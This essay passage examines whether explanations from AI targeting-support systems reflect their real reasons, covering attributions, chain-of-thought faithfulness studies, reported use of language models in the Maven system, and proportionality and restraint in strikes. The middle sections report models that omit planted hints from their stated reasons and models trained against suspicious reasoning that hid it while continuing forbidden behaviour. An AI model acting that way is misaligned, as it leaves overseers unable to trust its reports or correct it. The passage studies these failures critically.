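These estimates depend on the method. Even in the simple example, the database entry adds a fixed amount to the total, but its effect on the probability depends on the order in which the software adds the inputs. The entry raises the probability by 38 percentage points if it comes first, 46 if it comes after the vehicle movement, and 30 if it comes last. A common method, which uses Shapley values from game theory, averages over every possible order and gives 38. All these figures are correct, but an analyst who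 sees 30 on one screen and 46 on another may think the two systems disagree about the building.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, list further problems with explanations that software fits to a model afterwards. Such explanations may miss what caused the output. Two that fit equally well may look quite different, and a tiny change to the input may change the explanation a lot.

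A heat map is an attribution for an image. The software covers one patch of the image at a time, or calculates how sensitive the score is to each pixel, then colours the parts that affect the score most. The map shows where those parts are but not what the model identified there. A red patch on the roof could mean that the model detected an aerial or that it misclassified a shadow as one. If the system also used the database, a heat map of the drone image would not show that.

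### Counterfactuals, past cases and citations

A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have altered the result. Suppose the headquarters lists only buildings that score at least 0.9. Removing any one of the three pieces of evidence would take this building off the list, so the software could truthfully display "Without the vehicle movement, this building would not be listed". Such software usually looks for the smallest change that is enough, which here is removing the vehicle movement, because it adds the least to the score. The explanation would therefore show the analyst the weakest evidence and omit the database entry.

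Software can also show past cases that resemble the new one. An analyst might see three earlier buildings with similar radio traffic, all labelled as command posts. But the next seven closest matches may have been relief offices, and some labels may be wrong if staff counted every collapsed building as a success.

Combining several kinds of explanation may not solve these problems. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting \[this\] fundamentally biased system*, tested explanations of a system that predicts where crimes will happen. The explanations gave the weight of each factor, a similar past case and the system's uncertainty, and came as text, pictures or both. No format produced appropriate trust among 180 lay people or 12 retired Dutch police officers. The officers trusted the system more when they saw text and pictures together, but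 they did not make better decisions. With about three officers in each condition, these results are only suggestive.

Citations come closest to showing provenance, because the analyst can open the document and read its date. Some software finds documents first and has a language model write an answer from them, while other software looks for supporting documents after the answer is written. In both cases the analyst can confirm that a document supports the claim, but not that it influenced the recommendation. Several citations may also rely on the same informant, and the software may have left out a document that contradicts them.

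### Matching a model's answers for the wrong reasons

Lakkaraju and Bastani showed that an explanation can pass an obvious test, predicting the model's answers, and still be badly misleading. They built a model to predict whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime, and they made it use race and gender. They generated simple rules that gave the same answer as the model in 98.2% of cases without mentioning race or gender. The rules relied instead on facts that law students had called relevant, such as whether a defendant had missed court dates before. This was possible because race and gender are correlated with other facts in the data.

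The researchers showed 41 law students either the model's real rules or one of three explanations, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Of those who saw the real rules, 9.1% said yes, compared with 88% of those who saw a misleading explanation. When an explanation left out race and gender, as well as the facts students considered relevant, 70% said yes. All the students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are rough, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

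Lakkaraju and Bastani designed their explanations to mislead, so their experiment cannot show how often ordinary explanations mislead. But an explanation could also mislead in targeting without anyone intending it. Suppose a system rates men mainly by the district they live in, and an explanation fitted afterwards cites the phone numbers they call. If people in that district tend to call the same numbers, the explanation will match nearly every rating. Because it doesn't mention district, an operator who would have objected to rating men that way will see no reason to object.

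Questioning the system may offer some protection. Six other students could ask for different explanations, such as how the model treated people of different races, and only one of them trusted the model. But an operator would think to ask about the district only if she already suspected it.

### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can explain a recommendation in fluent prose. Such explanations are the easiest kind to read, and perhaps the easiest to mistake for an account of how the system reached its recommendation. The model generates an explanation as it does any other text, by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and this process does not guarantee that the explanation matches the calculations behind the recommendation.

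*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes what researchers found when they looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model partly used something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

Many current models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This working can affect the answer, because the model reads it back as it continues. But the model may also use shortcuts that never appear in the text. Barez and colleagues therefore count a reasonable-sounding explanation as faithful only if its steps affect the answer and include every important influence on it. A language model that recommended the building mainly because of the database entry but wrote only about radio traffic and cars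 would fail the second requirement.

### Planted hints and deliberate errors

Researchers cannot tell from a model's text alone whether it gives the model's true reasons, so they test faithfulness by changing something and observing the effect. In the most common test, they ask a question, ask it again with a suggested answer attached, and look for cases where the model switches to that answer. In those cases the suggestion probably influenced the answer, so a faithful explanation should mention it.

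*CRoS* (2026) describes a test in which seven versions of a model, each trained differently, had to give the next number in a sequence. All seven correctly answered 1, but switched to 0 when the researchers planted that wrong answer as a hint. Most gave a plausible reason for choosing 0 without mentioning the hint. Two did mention it, including the version trained with the paper's own method.

A planted answer resembles the old entry in the command-post case. Both state a conclusion outright, which a model can adopt and then justify with other reasons. Before anyone relies on a targeting system, testers could check for this by labelling a school as a barracks in a practice database and seeing whether the system's written reasons mention the label.

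Another test is to put a mistake into the model's working, or delete a step, and check whether the answer changes. If it does not, the model probably did not need that step. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) finds that the effect of such errors depends on how difficult the task is. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) likewise cites research in which the working tended to be faithful when the model needed it to solve the problem. This is mildly encouraging for complicated intelligence questions, but less so for questions about a building whose database entry already supplies the answer. Barez and colleagues caution that edited working may be so unlike anything the model would write that the model responds oddly for that reason alone.

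Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, judge explanations by whether they help predict what a model will do when its input is edited. In one case, the model Gemma misstated the range of a short computer function in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", which did not describe what they did. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts, which is good evidence that the original names had caused it.

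An analyst could test a recommendation the same way, by running the system again without the database entry. If the score falls from 0.92 to 0.62, she knows the entry mattered, regardless of the written explanation. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, at one or two dollars, though a classified system might cost more to run. They also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity. None of them helped another AI predict the effect of an edit better than it could from the conversation alone, so rerunning the model currently seems more dependable than reading its internal activity.

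### How often the stated reasons leave out the hint

In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two models that write out their reasoning. When a planted hint had influenced the answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1, according to Barez and colleagues' summary of the results.

Richard Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) extended the test to 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The share of influential hints acknowledged in a model's written reasoning ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models. Model family and training method predicted these rates better than model size did.

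Operators may never see a model's working, however, because software often displays only the final answer and the reasons given with it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young compared the working with the answer in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. The hint was mentioned in both in 32.4% of cases, only in the working in 55.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. Someone who read only the answers would therefore have seen no mention of the hint in about two-thirds of cases. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned the hint in its working 93% of the time but in none of its 819 answers.

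These figures are imprecise. Young counted a mention whenever words such as "source" or "pattern" appeared, but these words can occur for other reasons, and the method misses paraphrases. He also reports that results can differ by as much as 30 percentage points depending on the method used to judge faithfulness. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can exaggerate unfaithfulness. Exam questions with planted answers are also very different from intelligence files, so a targeting system may omit its real reasons at different rates.

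Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, also reports progress, describing the written reasoning of a later model, Opus 4.8, as a good reflection of what the model goes on to do. This is a developer's assessment of its own product. It also concerns a slightly different quality from faithfulness, because reasoning that accurately predicts a model's next action might still omit why the model chose it.

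Training can make explanations worse as well as better. In research that Barez and colleagues describe, models penalised in training for suspicious-looking written reasoning learned to make it look innocent while continuing the forbidden behaviour. If an armed force trained a model by rewarding explanations that its officers found convincing, the explanations could become more convincing without becoming more faithful.

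### Language models in targeting software

The problem has become practical because language models are reportedly now used in the Maven Smart System. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), citing the Washington Post, says that Maven with Claude generated hundreds of possible targets before the war, gave their coordinates and ranked them. According to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish summary of BBC reporting, language models also helped prepare one-page reports for superiors. A commander who reads one may be reading a model's account of why a building matters. It is unclear how often these reports give reasons for choosing a target, or how much analysts rewrite them.

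Any weakness in these accounts could affect many people. A Pentagon official said that more than 100,000 personnel use Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

The models behind Maven have also been changing. In September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that its work had moved off Claude months earlier and that users had tried newer versions of ChatGPT and Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department was still using Claude, including in operations against Iran, until about a week before it announced that it had stopped (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, republished by MyJoyOnline).

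The switch, whenever it happened, could have changed how faithful the written reasons were without operators noticing. The most and least faithful models in Young's tests were 50 percentage points apart, and both wrote fluent explanations.

### Checking the claims instead of the model

An unfaithful explanation can still be useful if the operator can check its claims. Barez and colleagues give the example of a medical model that diagnoses a disease by copying the answer from a similar case in its training data, then justifies the diagnosis with textbook medicine. The justification does not describe how the model reached the diagnosis, but a doctor can compare it with the patient's symptoms and confirm or reject the diagnosis.

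The reply also works for the command post, provided the analyst checks the software's claims. Suppose the software writes that encrypted radio traffic comes from the building and that cars arrive at night, but omits the database entry. The analyst checks both claims, which may take a long time, and finds them true. She now has evidence about the building, and it does not matter how the software came to mention it.

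She would be wrong to treat this as confirmation of the 0.92. In the simple model, the two facts she has checked support a probability of only about 0.62, and the rest of the score comes from an entry she has never seen. She avoids this mistake if she sets the score aside and asks whether the evidence she has confirmed would justify a strike by itself. If she instead concludes that the score is sound because the explanation was accurate, an accurate but incomplete explanation has misled her more effectively than an obviously false one could.

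A language model that has classified a building as a command post may also present only the facts that support that classification. The analyst therefore needs some evidence gathered independently of the software, such as the results of a search for other uses of the building.

Barez and colleagues warn that such explanations can also hide systematic errors. The analyst may judge this building correctly while the same neglected database inflates the scores of 300 others. The people who maintain the system won't know what to repair unless they know what drove its recommendations.

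An inaccurate explanation could also mislead investigators after a mistaken strike. War on the Rocks notes that the review of an erroneous American strike in Kabul in 2021 could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. If a language model's explanation cited radio intercepts and cars as evidence of a command post, but its recommendation depended on a nine-year-old database entry, investigators who had only that explanation might spend months on the intercepts and cars. They might leave the old entry in the database, where another search could retrieve it. To avoid this, a military would have to keep the inputs, their dates and the version of the model, so that investigators could rerun the model with each piece of evidence removed in turn.

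## Whether explanations help with proportionality and restraint

Analysts can check facts such as who owns an aerial or how old a database entry is, but whether the deaths of people next door would be excessive is a judgement. Even after staff have established that a building is a command post, the commander still has to decide whether the harm to the neighbours is acceptable and whether to attack at all.

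### How a commander weighs harm against advantage

Under the proportionality rule, civilian harm includes injuries and damage as well as deaths. The military advantage must be "concrete and direct", such as cutting an enemy brigade's communications during tomorrow's river crossing. A vague hope of lowering enemy morale does not count. The commander first reduces the harm as far as she feasibly can, for example by choosing a smaller bomb or an hour when people are out. She then weighs the remaining harm against the advantage she expects.

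The proportionality rule concerns expected civilian harm and anticipated military advantage, so a strike's lawfulness does not depend on its outcome. Lawyers ask what a reasonable commander with the same information would have concluded, so a commander's sincere belief that the strike was proportionate is not enough. Chatham House (2018) notes that the information "reasonably available" for estimating civilian harm varies greatly between planned attacks and attacks made in the heat of battle. A staff with three days to study a command post should know much more about the neighbouring houses than a patrol under fire.

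Reasonable commanders may still disagree. In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) asked experts in law and ethics, military officers and lay people to make proportionality decisions. The experts and officers understood the principle and responded to the relevant facts, but their answers did not converge. The researchers had hoped that the experts would help them work out how many civilian deaths a given military advantage could justify, but the experts could not. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, 289 academics from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 American citizens considered two wartime scenarios. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American ones.

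### Who is in the houses and what the target is worth

An explanation can give a commander better information about both the expected civilian harm and the military advantage of a strike. Suppose software estimates that a strike on a command post would kill four civilians. That figure is an average, and very different situations could produce it. Families may sleep in the nearby houses every night, in which case a strike would probably kill about four people. Or the families may have fled, leaving the houses empty except on one night in five, when 20 people shelter there and a strike would kill them all (0.2 × 20 = 4). If an explanation shows the commander that the second situation applies, she can use an hour of drone video to find out whether a strike would kill 20 people or none.

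Doubt about the building also affects the weighing, although the law deals with it mainly through the duty to verify targets. Suppose the building is either a command post or a relief office with ten people inside, all of whom would die. If the probability that it is a command post is 0.92, the average number of civilian deaths rises from 4 to 4.8 (4 + 0.08 × 10). If the analyst discards the nine-year-old database entry and the probability falls to 0.62, the average is 7.8, and the chance that the strike achieves nothing rises from 8% to 38%.

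The software might also rate the target's importance as nine out of ten. An explanation could show that this rating reflects the volume of radio traffic, which a busy supply office might match. The commander would then know to ask how quickly the brigade could set up another headquarters. If that takes two hours, the strike may save many of her own troops if they attack within that time, but may gain almost nothing if they attack next week.

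Counterfactual explanations may be more useful here than for identifying the building. An explanation such as "At 3 p.m. the estimate would be one death" shows the commander a way to spare people by changing the time of the strike, but she still has to decide whether one death would be excessive.

### Turning civilian harm into a number

Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar, warns that such figures can distort the judgement they are meant to inform. In her 2025 policy note, she argues that AI decision support continues a long trend of translating legal and ethical judgements into thresholds and statistics. She fears that commanders will come to treat proportionality as a calculation and neglect what the calculation leaves out.

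The trend towards quantification goes back at least to the Vietnam War, when the American military used the Hamlet Evaluation System to score villages on measures such as enemy presence and government control. Some inputs were subjective and people manipulated the data, so the scores poorly reflected events on the ground. Critics use the term "McNamara fallacy", after the US defence secretary Robert McNamara, for ignoring whatever is hard to measure. Later software, including a tool nicknamed "Bugsplat", estimated the civilian harm from planned strikes. Such models often omit secondary explosions and are poorly suited to measuring the harm to a town when its clinic closes.

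Dorsey's main example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needs a superior's approval. American cut-offs ranged from zero to 30, and the Pentagon had dropped them from its doctrine by 2018. The cut-offs determined who could approve a strike and were never meant to define how many deaths were excessive. But a commander with a cut-off of ten may come to see nine deaths as acceptable, even when the target is minor and waiting an hour would save all nine.

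This argument is plausible but mainly historical and theoretical. It does not show that commanders who see estimates approve more harmful strikes than commanders who don't. Avoiding numbers also has dangers, since "some risk to civilians" could mean one death or 30. Dorsey herself accepts that AI systems can sometimes help to protect civilians.

Whether explaining a number corrects the problem depends on what the explanation contains. A note that the estimate covers blast deaths in two houses, but not fire or the loss of the clinic, would remind the commander of what she still has to consider. A breakdown into 2.3 deaths in one house and 1.7 in the other might distract her from those things by drawing her into an argument about decimals. Because of anchoring, she may also find it harder to move away from an estimate of four deaths if it is well explained than if it is given without explanation.

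Knowing where the data came from would have helped with the hamlet scores, because much of what was wrong with them came from the inputs. It would not help with a cut-off, because a commander can learn exactly why the estimate is nine and still not know why somebody set the limit at ten.

If software went further and labelled a strike "proportionate", its developers would have had to decide how many civilian lives a given military advantage was worth, a question on which the experts in De Wijze and colleagues' study could not agree. A faithful explanation would be valuable because it would reveal that decision. A commander who read that the system valued a brigade headquarters at 12 civilian lives would at least know that someone else had done the weighing for her.

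### Lawful targets that people hesitate to attack

A good commander would refuse some strikes that pass the proportionality test. The philosopher Michael Walzer collected the "naked soldier" cases, stories of soldiers who had an enemy in their sights but held back because they had seen him as a person.

Wood and Rebera use these cases to illustrate practical judgement, the ability to see what matters in a situation without working it out from rules. They think people develop it through experience and habit. Someone with good judgement can also notice a detail she was not looking for and stop, which is hard to ensure with a checklist.

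Suppose that in the invented case, the drone video shows the brigade's staff loading trucks six hours before a ceasefire. The staff remain lawful targets until the ceasefire begins, but a commander might decide that killing them now would achieve little and endanger the peace. The simple scoring system described earlier would add 1.2 for the vehicle movement. Its explanation would list the trucks as evidence for the target, although they are the best reason not to attack.

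Attributions cover only a model's inputs, so they omit a ceasefire that was never an input. Developers can add a standing warning about what the system does not consider, such as ceasefires, surrender negotiations and funerals. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) examines this kind of prompt outside the military and cautions that it could be a "double-edged sword", because people's ability to reason about what a model cannot observe may vary from case to case.

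An analyst who learns that the system cannot detect uniforms might double count evidence. She might notice uniforms on the video and raise her confidence well above 0.92, although the system had already detected the soldiers' presence from their vehicles. The experiments in that paper found no double counting, but they did not involve targeting. A standing warning also covers only the omissions that somebody anticipated, and few developers would think to list sunbathing, for example. The commander may be more likely to notice an unexpected reason for restraint if she watches some of the video herself.

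Wood and Rebera go too far in suggesting that developers would probably have built these human abilities into machines if the abilities could be codified. Modern AI systems learn many things that nobody has written down as rules, and image models can describe a man bathing or people loading a truck. Software could bring such details to a commander's attention, but she would still have to decide whether they were a reason to hold back.

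Human discretion can also increase harm. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) defend people's freedom to refrain from lawful force, which they see as central to the law of war. In a related essay, they acknowledge that people also use excessive force out of fear, revenge or hatred. A commander may ignore the trucks because she wants to punish the brigade, and an explanation of the software's score is unlikely to change that.

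### When lawful targets become plentiful

Shany and Shereshevsky first argued against autonomous weapons on the ground that they might attack every lawful target they found. They thought this argument generally did not apply to decision-support systems, because an operator can still refuse. Their later argument, which Shereshevsky summarises, concerns the number of targets. The law limits the harm that armed forces may do, and in practice they usually do less than it allows. If software removes the limit on how many targets they can find, the harm they do may move closer to the legal maximum without anyone breaking the law, and what the two scholars call the principle of restraint would be lost.

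Good explanations would not prevent civilian deaths from mounting over a campaign, because each explanation concerns a single target. Suppose every strike is expected to kill two civilians, and reasonable commanders would judge each one proportionate. Fifty strikes would kill about 100 civilians, and 5,000 would kill about 10,000. Each strike's explanation would be accurate but would not show the total. Better explanations might even speed the campaign up by settling doubts that used to delay approvals.

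A longer list of targets does not necessarily lead to more strikes, however, because the supply of aircraft, bombs and crews also limits how many a force can carry out. A commander with enough bombs for ten targets can choose the ten that endanger the fewest civilians from a list of 50 lawful targets, but has less choice if the list contains only ten. A longer list could therefore save lives if the number of strikes stays the same. Shereshevsky leaves open whether forces fighting a bitter urban war would cause much less destruction without these systems, or would attack as many targets as people could find.

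One remedy he and Shany explore is a stricter proportionality rule for strikes that use decision-support systems. The law could presume a strike illegal if the civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or allow civilian harm only for high-value targets. He concedes that "high value" is hard to define, and that the rule might encourage defenders to hide among civilians. Commanders may also treat any harm below a fixed threshold as acceptable, which is the weakness Dorsey sees in cut-off values. The threshold would not limit the total harm from 5,000 strikes that each fell just under it.

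A running total of strikes and expected civilian harm might help more than explanations with harm that accumulates across strikes. If the screen showed that this would be the day's 61st strike and that the first 60 had an expected toll of 118 civilians, the commander would learn something she could not get from any explanation of the target. Her superiors need this information even more because they decide the scale of the campaign.

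### Whether reliance weakens moral skill

Restraint also depends on commanders being used to exercising it. Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the US Army Command and General Staff School, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (InterAgency Journal, 2026) that repeatedly deferring to decision-support systems could erode this ability. They call this process moral deskilling. They draw on Aristotle, who held that people become just by doing just acts and that practical wisdom also grows through use. On this view, an officer who regularly lets software do the deliberating gets used to deferring and has less practice at making the judgement.

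Their argument applies even when the software is right. A commander might make better decisions with a system for five years and then decide badly on the day the enemy jams it. They do not want officers to avoid AI, since someone who routinely ignores a tool that would improve her decisions may lack prudence. They recommend that officers train both with and without AI.

Ringquist and Thompson report no measurements of officers' judgement before and after they used such systems. They describe the speed of AI-assisted targeting in Gaza, but say that whether the leaders involved lost skill is beyond the article's scope. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where doctors who had grown used to AI support reportedly became worse at detecting signs of cancer. Detecting a growth in an image is more like recognising a command post than deciding whether to spare one. This evidence therefore makes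 a loss of analysts' skill more credible, but it is much weaker evidence about moral skill.

In peacetime, most officers rarely face real decisions about civilian deaths, so they have little everyday practice to lose by using AI decision support. A system might even give them more practice than their predecessors had if it presented difficult cases in exercises and made them write down their own decisions before showing its estimates.

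Wood and Rebera's answer to deskilling is to use opaque systems sparingly. They treat judgement as a finite resource that runs down with fatigue and stress, and say a commander should delegate a task only if she would otherwise run out of judgement before making the decisions that matter. On their account, if she delegates a task and still has plenty of judgement left at the end of the day, she delegated too early.

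This is a useful warning against delegating out of convenience, but it is hard to apply. Nobody can measure how much judgement a commander has left, and tired people often misjudge how tired they are. A commander who planned to finish every day exhausted would also have nothing left for a surprise attack that night. Wood and Rebera accept that a single skill could still decline if commanders always delegated the same task first, and they know of no sure way to prevent this.

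Explanations could strengthen or weaken a commander's moral skill. An explanation that lists unresolved questions gives her something to deliberate about, but one that supplies a finished justification lets her sign off without deliberating. Researchers could test which effect occurs by randomly assigning officers to train for several months with explanations, with recommendations alone, or without software, and then having them all decide new cases unaided.

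### Assessing decisions without an answer key

Those researchers would need a way to tell whether the officers' decisions had improved. De Wijze and colleagues assessed reliability by three criteria: whether experts agree, whether they respond to relevant facts, and whether they resist biases. Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon had already measured responsiveness to facts in *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, an experiment with 331 lawyers and legal academics. The participants' judgements about targeted killings did respond to facts that ought to matter.

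Researchers could adapt these methods to explanations by showing some commanders a recommendation alone and others the same recommendation with an explanation.

| Quality | What the researchers would do | Sign of better judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Change the number of people next door and nothing else | Approvals fall further as the number rises |
| Robustness | Change the casualty cut-off on the screen | Views on whether the harm is excessive stay the same |
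| Consistency | Show the same case again weeks later, with different names and places | The commander more often reaches the same decision |
| Quality of reasons | Have experienced commanders and lawyers review written reasons | They find more of the decisions defensible |

Suppose commanders without explanations approve 70% of strikes when four civilians are at risk and 30% when 40 are. With explanations, they approve 85% and 75%. The difference has shrunk from 40 percentage points to 10, so the number of civilians at risk now affects approvals less. That would be worrying even if we didn't know the correct decision in either case. The Israeli experiments varied collateral damage, so their data might already allow this comparison.

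The robustness test would directly address Dorsey's concern. If commanders call nine deaths excessive when the screen shows a cut-off of five, but acceptable when it shows a cut-off of 20, the cut-off has influenced a judgement it was not meant to decide. Researchers could then add an explanation of the casualty estimate and test whether it made the effect smaller or larger.

Agreement between commanders is a weaker measure, because commanders who see the same estimate with the same persuasive explanation may agree more only because they have all anchored on one number. Consistency is also weak, since a commander who approves everything is perfectly consistent. Researchers should therefore give weight to either measure only when commanders also remain sensitive to the relevant facts.

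Reviewers of commanders' written reasons should not know how the strike turned out or whether the commander had seen an explanation. They should ask whether a reasonable commander could have made the decision, since reasonable commanders may reach incompatible decisions. Mentions of important facts that were in the file but not in the explanation, such as a clinic that opened last week, would be especially informative. If commanders who see explanations mention such facts less often than those who do not, the explanations may be narrowing their attention.

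Kovite's examples of people defending choices they never made suggest that written reasons can also be rationalisations. Comparing the written reasons with the sensitivity results would expose some of these. If a commander writes that the neighbours' safety was decisive, but approves the same strikes whether four or 40 people live next door, she has probably not described her actual reasons.

Similar reviews could continue outside the laboratory. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute concludes from the experts' disagreement that those applying proportionality should focus on the process before an attack and on investigating civilian harm afterwards. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical article on the same disagreement, suggests viewing the principle through virtue ethics, which would shift attention towards the decision-maker's character. A headquarters could combine the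 two approaches by having commanders and lawyers from outside the unit review a random sample of decisions each month. The sample should include strikes that commanders refused, because reviewing only completed strikes would not show whether anyone was still exercising restraint.
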